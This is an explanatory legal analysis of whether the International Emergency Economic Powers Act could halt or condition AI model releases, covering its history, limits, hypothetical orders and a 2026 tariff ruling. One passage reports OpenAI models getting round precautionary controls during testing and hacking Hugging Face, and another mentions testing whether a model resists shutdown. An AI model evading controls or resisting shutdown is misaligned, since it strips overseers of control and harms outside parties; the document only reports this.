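# Can the International Emergency Economic Powers Act be used to halt or condition an AI release?

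## The emergency powers act and the ways an AI model is released

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US federal law and the main legal basis of American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can use the act to freeze property in which foreigners have a stake and to regulate or forbid dealings in it. Presidents have used it to block the assets of the Iranian government since 1979 and those of terrorist groups since 1995. Congress has passed no law requiring a government check before an AI model is released, which has raised the question of whether a president could use IEEPA to stop a developer from releasing a model or to attach conditions to the release.

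### Why a compulsory halt needs a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a review of powerful models before release. It gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may, but need not, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners.

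An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The White House called off a signing planned for May because Trump feared the order would cause American companies to lose their lead over China. Officials had become more open to some kind of review after Anthropic, a leading US developer, announced in April that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit flaws in software.

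Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing, but the text is narrower than that. It stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, and it takes away no power that Congress has granted elsewhere. Section 5 preserves the "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". This president or a later one could also revoke the whole order by signing another.

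So the June order does not provide for a compulsory halt, but it does not rule one out either. A president who wants to bind a private company has to find the power elsewhere, and citing an emergency is not enough by itself. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes the leading example, from 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from using emergency authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

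Congress could pass a new law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one attempt, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access before a first release. The agency would have 30 days to complete its evaluation, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. The bill went to two House committees.

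The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, and the executive order of the same day puts no duties on private parties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December: an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026, and a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of this would let the government stop a company determined to release a model, so it would have to rely on existing statutes. It used one of them, export-control law, against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and IEEPA is the other obvious candidate.

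### From the Trading with the Enemy Act to IEEPA

IEEPA grew out of an older statute that presidents had used well beyond its original scope. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history and legal guide from the Congressional Research Service, traces it to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Section 5(b) of that act let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and other countries. It did not cover credit for purely domestic transactions.

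That boundary held until 1933. In his first act as president, Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) to close every bank in the country for four days, although the country was at peace and the transactions were mostly domestic. Three days later Congress approved the closure and amended the section to cover any national emergency that a president declared. The House passed the bill after 38 minutes of debate and without printed copies. In 1941 Congress widened the section again, letting the president take permanent ownership of foreign property (called "vesting") and regulate any property in which a foreign country or foreign national had an interest. The 1977 act uses nearly the same phrase about foreign interests in property, and much of the argument about AI depends on it.

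After the war the emergencies stayed in force, and presidents used them for new purposes. Truman declared one in 1950 over Korea. Lyndon Johnson relied on that declaration in 1968 to limit American companies' investments abroad, because he was worried about the balance of payments. Richard Nixon declared another in 1971 and put a 10% surcharge on dutiable imports. By the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias had found four declared emergencies still in effect, the oldest from March 1933, and at least 470 statutes that gave the executive significant emergency powers. A House report called the 1917 act "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". The president did not have to consult Congress or report to it, there was no time limit, and the measures seldom had much to do with the emergency that supposedly justified them.

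Congress answered with two laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for declaring, renewing and ending an emergency. In December 1977, Congress confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed IEEPA, which gave the president a smaller set of powers for peacetime emergencies. As Casey and colleagues record, the Senate report listed powers the drafters had deliberately left out, including those to vest property, seize records and "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". The last omission is a problem for anyone who wants to use IEEPA to stop an American company from selling an American model to American customers. In 2001 Congress restored a narrow vesting power for use against those behind an armed attack or hostilities, and George W. Bush used it on Iraqi state property in 2003.

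### How a president puts the act to work

The president first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to name the statutes the administration will use, send the declaration to Congress immediately, and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

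IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the powers, and then to report to it. The report must cover the circumstances, why they amount to a foreign threat, which powers and measures the administration will use, why those measures are necessary and which countries they concern. The foreign threat would be hard to explain if a company had trained the model in California.

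Presidents usually delegate these powers to a department, either in the executive order that declares the emergency or in a later one. For asset freezes this is the Treasury, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes the regulations, names the people and companies whose property banks must freeze, and grants licences for exceptions. For technology it can be the Commerce Department, which Trump authorised in 2019 to prohibit certain dealings in communications technology from foreign adversaries. An order on AI models would more likely go to Commerce, which already runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department then acts by general rule or by an order to a named company.

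A company that disobeys faces penalties that Congress last raised in 2007. The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and inflation adjustments have since raised the $250,000 figure. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Attempts and conspiracies are also violations. Each forbidden transaction can be a separate violation, so a developer that kept serving thousands of customers would quickly increase its potential penalties.

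While the powers remain in use, the president reports to Congress every six months. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which presidents nearly always do. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists November 2025 as the most recent time Trump continued the Iranian emergency of November 1979. The same table records that a second Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the sanctions programme still continues.

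In 1977, the House committee thought that emergencies were "by their nature rare and brief". According to Casey and colleagues, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by 15 January 2024, and 39 were still in force. The average emergency lasted nearly nine years. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a more recent figure of 48 emergencies in force under all statutes, and other public lists give slightly higher figures.

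Congress has little chance of ending an emergency against the president's will. The 1976 law originally let the two chambers do so by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*, and two years later Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Diamond calls that hurdle effectively insurmountable. As of January 2024, Congress had never ended an emergency under the 1976 law by resolution without the president's assent.

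That pushes the dispute into court, where the outcome usually depends on what the president did with the power. Diamond notes that judges often treat the declaration itself as a political question and decline to review it, but they do decide whether a measure exceeds the authority that Congress delegated. A developer who sues may not get to see all the evidence. Since 2001 the government has been able to show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side, and under the June order the tests used to mark a model as dangerous are classified.

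### Four things the act leaves alone

Section 1702(b) of the act, in title 50 of the United States Code, withholds four subjects from the president even in a properly declared emergency:

- The president may not regulate letters, telephone calls or other personal communications that transfer nothing of value.
- The president may not block donations of food, clothing, medicine and the like that are meant to relieve human suffering, except after finding that the donations would seriously hamper the response to the emergency or do certain other specified harm.
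- The president may not regulate the import or export of information or informational materials, apart from exports that certain other laws control.
- The president may not regulate transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as buying a ticket or paying for a hotel.

The third limit, an exception that Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994, matters most for AI. A model is stored as a file of numbers, and most of what it sends users is text. How far the exception protects the file or the text depends partly on what crosses the border, which varies considerably with the kind of release.

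### What a developer sends, and to whom

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the design of the network, and weights, which are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. Anyone who has both, along with suitable hardware, can run the model.

In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the model's weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, and people anywhere can download a copy. They run the model on their own machines and can alter it, for instance by training it further. The file passes from developer to host to downloader, usually without payment, and the developer seldom knows who the downloader is. Nobody can recall the copies, so an order against this kind of release would achieve little unless it came before the upload.

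With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A person using an app, or a customer's software using a programming interface (an API), sends a question to the servers and receives only the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. The provider generally has an account and a payment record for business customers and can cut any of them off immediately, so an order can still take effect months after the launch.

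Such access can also begin with a small group. The White House order is designed around that stage, since its 30-day period ends when the model is released to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch.

A model's answers, called outputs, may be prose, program code or images. With hosted access, the provider sends outputs to the user, who may pass them on to people who have never used the model, for example in a news article or a piece of software. With open weights, the downloader's own computer produces the outputs, so no provider sends them.

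Source code is the human-written program that trains or runs a model. Developers post it on sites such as GitHub, where other programmers can read, copy and run it. Code without weights does not give them the finished model, though someone with enough data and computing power could use it to train one. A research paper is available to anyone and explains in words and equations how its developers built the model and how well it performed, but it contains no software to run.

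Developers tend to combine these. An open-weight release commonly comes with code and a paper, while a hosted model may come with only a technical report. An order that prohibits only "the release" of a model doesn't specify which of these transfers the company must stop.

### Five test orders

Five hypothetical orders involving real companies cover most of what a president might want to do.

1. The domestic halt: a US developer may not release a model to anyone until the government has tested it. OpenAI has a new model ready for its ChatGPT subscribers, and the president forbids the launch, at home and abroad, until the NSA has finished its tests.
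2. The open-weight ban: a US developer may not publish a model's weights. Meta may go on offering a model through its own app, but may not put the weights on Hugging Face.
3. The foreign cut-off: a US developer must deny hosted access to foreign persons or to named countries. Anthropic has to close the account of a bank in Frankfurt and may keep serving the bank's American competitor in New York.
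4. The foreign-model ban: nobody may offer or download a foreign developer's model in the United States. Apple and Google must remove the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from their American app stores, and Hugging Face must block American downloads of its weights. A bill that MeriTalk describes, the China FIREWALL Act, would do much less, since it would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of the software that agencies buy.
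5. The cloud identification rule: US cloud providers must verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Amazon's cloud business has to establish who is behind a company in Singapore that rents several thousand AI chips, and has to tell the Commerce Department when that company starts to train a large model. This order stops no release, but it puts a condition on the computing that a developer needs beforehand.

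Each order must pass three tests. First, it must respond to a foreign threat, apply to foreign property and use a power that the act grants. Second, it must fall outside the exception for informational materials. Third, it must satisfy the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Each later section applies only one test to the five orders, so an order that passes one test may still fail another.

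## First test: a foreign threat, foreign property and a power the act grants

Under section 1701 of IEEPA, the president can use the act only to deal with a threat that comes from abroad. Section 1702(a) lists the president's powers under the act and limits the main ones to property in which a foreigner has some interest. Most plans to hold back an American model have trouble meeting these conditions, even before free speech is considered.

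### Where the threat comes from

The threat may be to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Section 1701(b) lets the president use the act's powers only to "deal with" the threat named in the emergency declaration, so a different threat requires a new declaration.

If a Chinese intelligence service broke into Anthropic's servers and copied the weights of an unreleased model, the theft would easily qualify as a foreign threat. The threat would come from the thieves, even though the servers and the model are American. A gang in Russia that used an American model to attack hospitals in Ohio would also qualify. The national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 likewise concerns harmful cyber activity by people abroad, whose targets are often American computers.

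An accident inside an American laboratory is much harder to treat as a foreign threat. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models got round precautionary controls during testing in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face, a danger that began with an American developer's own test. Section 1701 is about where a threat has its source, so arguing that an escaped model might do harm anywhere in the world would do little to show that the threat was foreign. The government could also argue that foreign competition pushes American laboratories to hurry, but that reasoning would turn carelessness in almost any American industry with foreign rivals into a foreign threat.

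A careful drafter would therefore describe the threat as foreign misuse, arguing that hostile hackers will use the model as soon as it is released. That is probably enough for a declaration, but it limits what the order can do. Testing whether the model helps hackers attack a power station would address the declared threat, but testing whether it resists its developer's attempts to shut it down would have little, if any, connection to that threat. The government would also have difficulty explaining how keeping the model from American schools and dentists deals with hackers abroad, although it could point out that foreigners open accounts under false names.

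Judges seldom question the emergency declaration. In the litigation over Trump's tariffs, which ended with *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review it, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the point. Judges may look harder at the link between the threat and the measure. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, held that tariffs on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods did not "deal with" drug smuggling, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. That reasoning is not binding, because the higher courts ruled against the tariffs on a different ground. But a developer would cite it against an order that stopped American customers from using a model because of what foreigners might do with it.

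### Emergencies that an order could borrow

By early December 2026, Trump had apparently not declared an emergency about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders "declared" one, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but only the president can legally do so. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Gioino expects a Senate majority to support him when he tries again in January.

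Trump's AI order of 29 September does not rest on an emergency either. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) opens by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, without naming IEEPA. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which required no special power. Trump has still used IEEPA for other purposes since he lost the tariff case. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which he issued in August, cites the act for an emergency over the electricity grid.

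An order could instead borrow an emergency that is already in force, and three come close to the subject.

- The 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity lets the Treasury block the property of people who carry out serious attacks from abroad. The conduct it covers includes stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage, so it suits a foreign company that steals model weights. In June 2025 Trump limited these sanctions to foreign persons. President Biden had relied on the same emergency in 2023 for his plan to make cloud companies identify foreign customers.
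- The 2019 emergency over foreign technology supply chains is the source of the Commerce Department's power over communications technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 Commerce used it to ban the sale of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software in the United States. It suits a Chinese model on the American market and is of little use against an American one.
- The 2023 emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies names AI among them. The threat it describes is progress by China in technologies with military uses, and the Treasury uses it to restrict what Americans may invest there.

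None of these covers an accident at an American laboratory. Relying on an old emergency doesn't save a president much anyway, since the president can declare a new one on the same day as the order. An old emergency that doesn't match the new order would also give a challenger an easy argument under section 1701(b).

### Foreign copying of American models

The threat officials discussed most in 2026 was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China's AI surge amid 'distillation' accusations*, White House officials said Moonshot had built it by copying the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model. BIS was also investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used restricted American chips.

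Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*. He added a condition the next day, saying sanctions were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He also mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, but that list falls under export-control law and doesn't depend on an IEEPA emergency.

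That line is legally hard to draw. A customer who pays for answers and trains a model on them may have broken a contract, but that falls short of stealing a trade secret. A company that opens false accounts to get around a ban on its country looks much more like a thief. Fedasiuk (2026) relies on this difference in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, arguing that existing law already allows sanctions on laboratories for industrial-scale fraud, as distinct from distillation itself.

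Congress could remove the doubt by describing the conduct in a statute and directing the president to use IEEPA's blocking power against it. It did something similar for trade secrets with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Biden signed in January 2023 and which requires sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant thefts. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would address AI models, but Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November 2026. The administration had also been slow to act. Zhou (2026), in the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action against the Chinese laboratories and no comprehensive new policy on distillation by mid-October.

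Sanctions of this kind would stop Americans from paying Moonshot, investing in it or renting it computing power, but they would not hold back an American release. Whether the sanctions could also stop Americans from downloading weights that Moonshot had already published depends on the informational-materials exception.

### What gives a foreigner an interest

The act's central power is in section 1702(a)(1)(B), which combines nine verbs, such as "regulate", "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of dealing, such as "transfer", "use" and "exportation". The power covers only property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". It binds Americans as well as foreigners, so a bank in Ohio must freeze an Iranian account when the president orders it. But the president may not use it to control the bank's business with its Ohio customers unless a foreigner has an interest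 in that business.

Courts read "any interest" broadly. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld limits on what American travellers could spend in Cuba, under nearly the same words in the Trading with the Enemy Act. The vote was 5 to 4, and most of the argument was about whether a 1977 savings clause had preserved the old power. The case is therefore a weaker precedent on the meaning of "any interest" than its frequent citation suggests.

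Two later cases are more relevant to AI because the property belonged to American organisations. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of two charities, the Global Relief Foundation in Illinois and the Holy Land Foundation in Texas, over suspected support for terrorism. Each argued that no foreigner had an interest in its money because an American corporation owned it.

A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this in *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002). Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that what mattered was who could control the assets and who benefited from them, not who held legal title. Global Relief spent its money on people abroad, which was enough to establish a foreign interest. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the appeals court in Washington held that the interest need not be legally enforceable. It accepted the Treasury's definition, which covers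 an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect.

A government lawyer defending an order against OpenAI or Meta would start from these two cases and could point to four groups of foreigners.

Foreign shareholdings are the least promising basis for finding a foreign property interest. Foreign investors own parts of the large American developers, but under ordinary company law a shareholder owns shares and the company owns its assets. The Treasury's definition does include indirect interests, but in practice OFAC treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned persons together own at least half of the company. A small foreign stake has therefore never been enough to freeze everything a company owns. If it were, IEEPA would cover nearly every company on the New York Stock Exchange, even though the act's drafters deliberately left out the power to regulate purely domestic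 transactions in 1977.

Foreign employees have even less of a claim to the model. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco has an interest in her salary and perhaps in some shares, but not in the weights she helped train.

Foreign customers have an interest in their accounts, but not in the model as a whole. The bank in Frankfurt from the third test order has a contract, some prepaid credit, the documents it has uploaded and the answers it gets back, all of which the president can regulate. The government might try to stretch *Global Relief* and argue that a model which serves foreigners exists partly for their benefit. The comparison is weak, because the charity held its money to give it away abroad, whereas OpenAI keeps its weights for its own profit and sells access to them. The bank's interest in its account does not extend to what OpenAI sells to a school in Denver.

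Foreign downloaders have no right to a model's weights until Meta publishes them under an open licence, which anyone in the world can then accept. An order against publication would therefore forbid the act that creates the foreign interest. The government can reasonably answer that OFAC's definition of property includes future and contingent interests, and that embargoes have always stopped exports that still belong to the American seller. But those embargoes usually name a country or a buyer, while a public upload has no named recipient and many of the downloads will be American. No court has decided whether the prospect of foreign downloads is enough on its own to establish a foreign interest in the weights.

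One of the nine verbs seems well suited to a pre-release halt. Since 2001 the president has been able to "block during the pendency of an investigation", which means freezing property before the case against its owner is finished. The Treasury froze Global Relief's assets this way. But this power requires a foreign interest, as the others do, and its use has had mixed results in court. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that the Treasury had violated the constitutional rights of another charity, KindHearts, by freezing its assets without a warrant or proper notice.

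### The tariff ruling of February 2026

The Supreme Court had said little about the verbs IEEPA uses to grant powers until 20 February 2026, when it held six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.

Trump had declared one emergency over drug smuggling and another over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under each. The drug tariffs were 25% on most Canadian goods and 10% on most Chinese ones. The trade-deficit tariffs were at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Two small businesses sued in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

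Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion of the Court, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined its main part. They accepted that "regulate" is a broad word. But many federal statutes give an agency power to regulate something, and the government couldn't name one that used "regulate" to include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, can regulate the trading of securities but can't tax it. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, the act's words about regulating exports would be partly unconstitutional.

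The majority then compared "regulate" with the other verbs in the list. Each describes something a president might do when "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and none of those actions raises money. The government argued that a president who can ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs from a ban in kind, not just degree, because it brings in revenue. He added that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs, and he declined to say how far the power to regulate imports goes in other respects.

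The older cases did not help the government. A specialised court had upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1975, but the majority thought that one cautious ruling from that court could not have settled what Congress understood the words to mean. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court had let President Ford charge licence fees on imported oil. But the trade statute in that case mentions duties and lets the president take whatever action he thinks necessary to adjust imports, and IEEPA does neither.

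Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine, the rule that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that this part is therefore not binding precedent. Roberts compared the case with earlier ones in which the Court had refused to read a huge power into general words, such as a power to cancel $430 billion in student loans. The government gave far larger figures for the tariffs, citing projections that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and saying that trade agreements which relied on them could be worth $15 trillion.

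Roberts refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes. He also refused one for foreign affairs, though in narrower terms. He wrote that the Constitution gives the power over peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, whatever might be true of other powers that touch on foreign affairs. The government could still argue that an order about foreign access to AI is different.

The other five opinions show how each group might approach an AI order:

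- Gorsuch treated the doctrine as a firm rule that protects Congress's powers, so the president must identify clear statutory authority for any extraordinary power.
- Barrett saw it as a way of finding the most natural meaning of a statute in its context. She would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to hand over a major power.
- Kagan, with Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the result without the doctrine. She multiplied the nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing to get 99 permitted actions, of which the other 98 clearly raise no revenue. She thought quotas and quarantines would fit the list well.
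- Jackson also relied on the committee reports of 1941 and 1977, which describe a power to freeze or control property in which foreigners have an interest.
- Thomas, who dissented, argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign trade, but may not delegate the making of general rules for private conduct at home, even in clear words.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined. He thought tariffs were a traditional way of regulating imports, and Congress must have known this in 1977, so soon after the Nixon and Ford measures. He found it odd that a president could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff. He also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion there. He warned that if the doctrine ruled out tariffs, it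 would presumably rule out import quotas too.

### From tariffs to AI

The ruling helps a president in one way. Tariffs failed because Congress had not listed them among the powers in the act, but it did list blocking, preventing and prohibiting. Roberts gave a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an example of proper use. An order forbidding Anthropic to serve customers in a named country is the same sort of measure, and both the majority and the dissenters described the act in terms that would cover it.

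Developers can also use the ruling to object to the scale of a general licensing requirement. Section 1702(a)(1) lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and OFAC has always worked by banning a class of dealings and then licensing exceptions. A licence for a particular foreign sale would fit that practice, but requiring every American developer to get a licence before releasing a model to anyone would be new, and would give one official a veto over a whole industry. No president has used IEEPA to decide which American products may be sold in America, and Roberts gave considerable weight to the same kind of novelty in the tariff case.

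The justices' votes probably depend on how foreign the order is. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would likely ask for clear authorisation for a general licensing regime. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito objected to using the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, but they accept it in domestic cases, and a rule about OpenAI's sales to Americans looks domestic. Up to six justices might therefore apply the doctrine to such a rule, but perhaps only three would apply it to an order limited to foreign customers. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would read the text in context in either case and look for the foreign property involved.

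A president might rely on the words "direct and compel" to order testing. In January 1981 President Carter used them to make American banks hand over Iranian assets under the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. The power can therefore be used to force a private company to act, but the banks were handing over Iranian property. An order telling OpenAI to deliver its own weights to the NSA would involve only American property.

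A testing condition stands a better chance as part of a licence. The president would first prohibit sales of access to foreign customers, then license any developer whose model had passed the government's tests. OpenAI could refuse the tests and keep its American business. The condition would still have to deal with the declared threat, so tests of hacking ability would be much legally safer than tests for political bias. Section 1702(a)(2) would also help, because it lets the president require records and reports about dealings the act covers. The government could use it to ask who the foreign customers are, and perhaps what tests the developer has run on the product it sells them.

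The tariff ruling makes a fee risky. A charge on each foreign subscription would raise revenue, which none of IEEPA's nine verbs allows, and the majority refused to extend *Algonquin*, which concerned licence fees, to IEEPA. A charge on sales abroad might also break the constitutional ban on export taxes, if a court treated access to a model as an exported article. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exporters because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of matching the services they used. A fee that only covered the cost of a test might therefore survive the ban, but another statute would have to authorize it. A president who wants the testing condition to survive would do better to have the government pay for the tests.

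### Why specialists disagree about IEEPA

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, lists IEEPA among the "particularly promising" laws for overseeing advanced AI. It notes that presidents had used IEEPA as the sole or main authority in 65 of 71 emergencies since 1976, and that Biden was already using it for cloud computing. It suggests a partial licensing regime in which cross-border deals depend on safety evaluations. Foreign companies would have to take safety measures before selling a model in the United States, and American laboratories would undergo evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

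The claim is more modest than "particularly promising" suggests. The memorandum concludes that existing laws could not support a full system of tracking and licensing. It also says it is uncertain whether the act's exceptions protect a transfer of weights overseas. It came out well before the tariff ruling.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote that IEEPA could be "dismissed fairly easily" as a basis for a review that the Trump administration was considering in May 2026. They reasoned that using the act to subject American companies to government review would stretch its meaning further than courts would probably allow. They did not elaborate, and their article deals mostly with voluntary testing and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply.

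The two pieces disagree less than they seem to. Ball and Frazier were considering a duty on an American company to submit its model before release, whoever its customers are. They are right about that duty, though they don't give the reason, which is the foreign-interest requirement. The memorandum's examples all involve sales across the border, and its case for those still looks sound after *Learning Resources*. But it describes the act a little too broadly, as covering transactions that involve a foreign country or national, when the statutory text requires a foreign interest in the property itself. This distinction matters considerably for a file that nobody abroad has downloaded yet, though not for a subscription sold in Frankfurt.

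### The five orders under this test

The domestic halt very probably fails. An accident would not be a foreign threat. Foreign hackers would be, but the order would still stop OpenAI from selling its own model to Americans, and no foreigner has an interest in those sales. The domestic halt is also the order most likely to trigger the major questions doctrine. A president could narrow the order by letting OpenAI launch in the United States but forbidding foreign sales until the NSA has finished its tests. OpenAI might then delay the whole launch, but the order would not require it to.

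The open-weight ban is the hardest of the five to predict. The threat is plausible, since foreign armies and criminals can download whatever Meta publishes, and the act's text includes "prevent", "transfer" and "exportation". The property requirement is doubtful because nobody abroad has an interest in the weights until Meta uploads them. Meta would also argue that the order keeps the weights from Americans. The government would reply, correctly, that a public upload cannot exclude foreigners, but that is also why the ban would cover so much domestic activity. A rule against sending the weights to named foreign recipients would be much easier to defend legally, but it would not stop publication.

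The foreign cut-off passes this test, at least for named countries. Anthropic's foreign customers have an interest in their accounts and contracts, and a ban on serving them is an ordinary use of the act. The president could rely on the 2015 emergency if the reason is hacking, but a new declaration would be safer. A cut-off for every foreigner is easier to challenge. The Frankfurt bank's nationality is enough to give the president power over its account, because section 1702 does not require the customer to come from the country behind the threat. But the government would still have to explain how closing a German bank's account deals with, say, Chinese espionage. It could say that spies work through front companies in friendly countries, and a court would probably defer to that.

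The foreign-model ban has the strongest case under this test. The 2019 emergency already covers technology from a foreign adversary, and Commerce has used it to remove foreign software from the American market. DeepSeek plainly has an interest in its app, its accounts and its contracts with the app stores. Its interest in the published weights is weaker because it has given everyone permission to use them, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. If an American company has retrained the weights and put its own version on Hugging Face, DeepSeek's remaining interest may be very small. The Straits Times mentioned reports in July 2026 that the government was considering a ban or curbs on foreign open models, to which 179 startups objected in a letter to the administration.

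The cloud identification rule also passes this test. The Singapore company's contract with Amazon is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and section 1702(a)(2) expressly allows the president to demand records and reports. The link to the 2015 emergency is reasonable as long as the rule concerns computing that foreigners could use for cyber attacks. The link would weaken if Commerce required reports on every large training run, including those for weather models.

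## Second test: the exception for informational materials

An order that deals with a foreign threat and foreign property is still invalid if it restricts imports or exports that section 1702(b)(3) of IEEPA protects as "information or informational materials". Congress wrote the exception with books, films and posters in mind and has not changed its wording since 1994, so courts have had to decide how it applies to software, data and technical advice.

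### The wording

The exception, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, has two sentences. The first describes the transfers that the president may not regulate or prohibit, and the second removes some exports from that protection. Litigants can use each phrase in the first sentence.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" is in the opening words of section 1702(b), so it applies to all four subjects that the act withholds from the president. Because of it, the government cannot let a book into the country while forbidding payment for it. But the phrase has limits. Daniel Walsh wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters, and OFAC refused him a licence. *Information Wants to Be Free* recounts his argument that the refusal indirectly regulated his imports, because he could not arrange them without going there. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1989), the government told the US District Court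 for the District of Columbia that the exception did not affect its control over what travellers spend in Cuba. The government won in that court and on appeal. A rule with some other main purpose can therefore survive even if it makes an import harder to arrange.

The exception applies to "importation from any country" and "exportation to any country," including adversaries, but only transfers that cross a border qualify. A Texas company's sale to a Texas school doesn't qualify, though the foreign-interest requirement usually protects that seller anyway.

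The phrase "whether commercial or otherwise" means that a seller does not lose protection by charging. This makes the exception much more useful to a business than the one for letters and telephone calls.

In 1994, Congress added the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission," so the exception treats a download the same as a disc sent by mail.

The statute does not define the exception's key phrase, "any information or informational materials". It gives twelve examples, introduced by "including but not limited to". Eight date from 1988: publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilms, microfiche and tapes. Congress added compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds in 1994. Something missing from the list may still qualify, but the examples are the best evidence in the text of what Congress had in mind.

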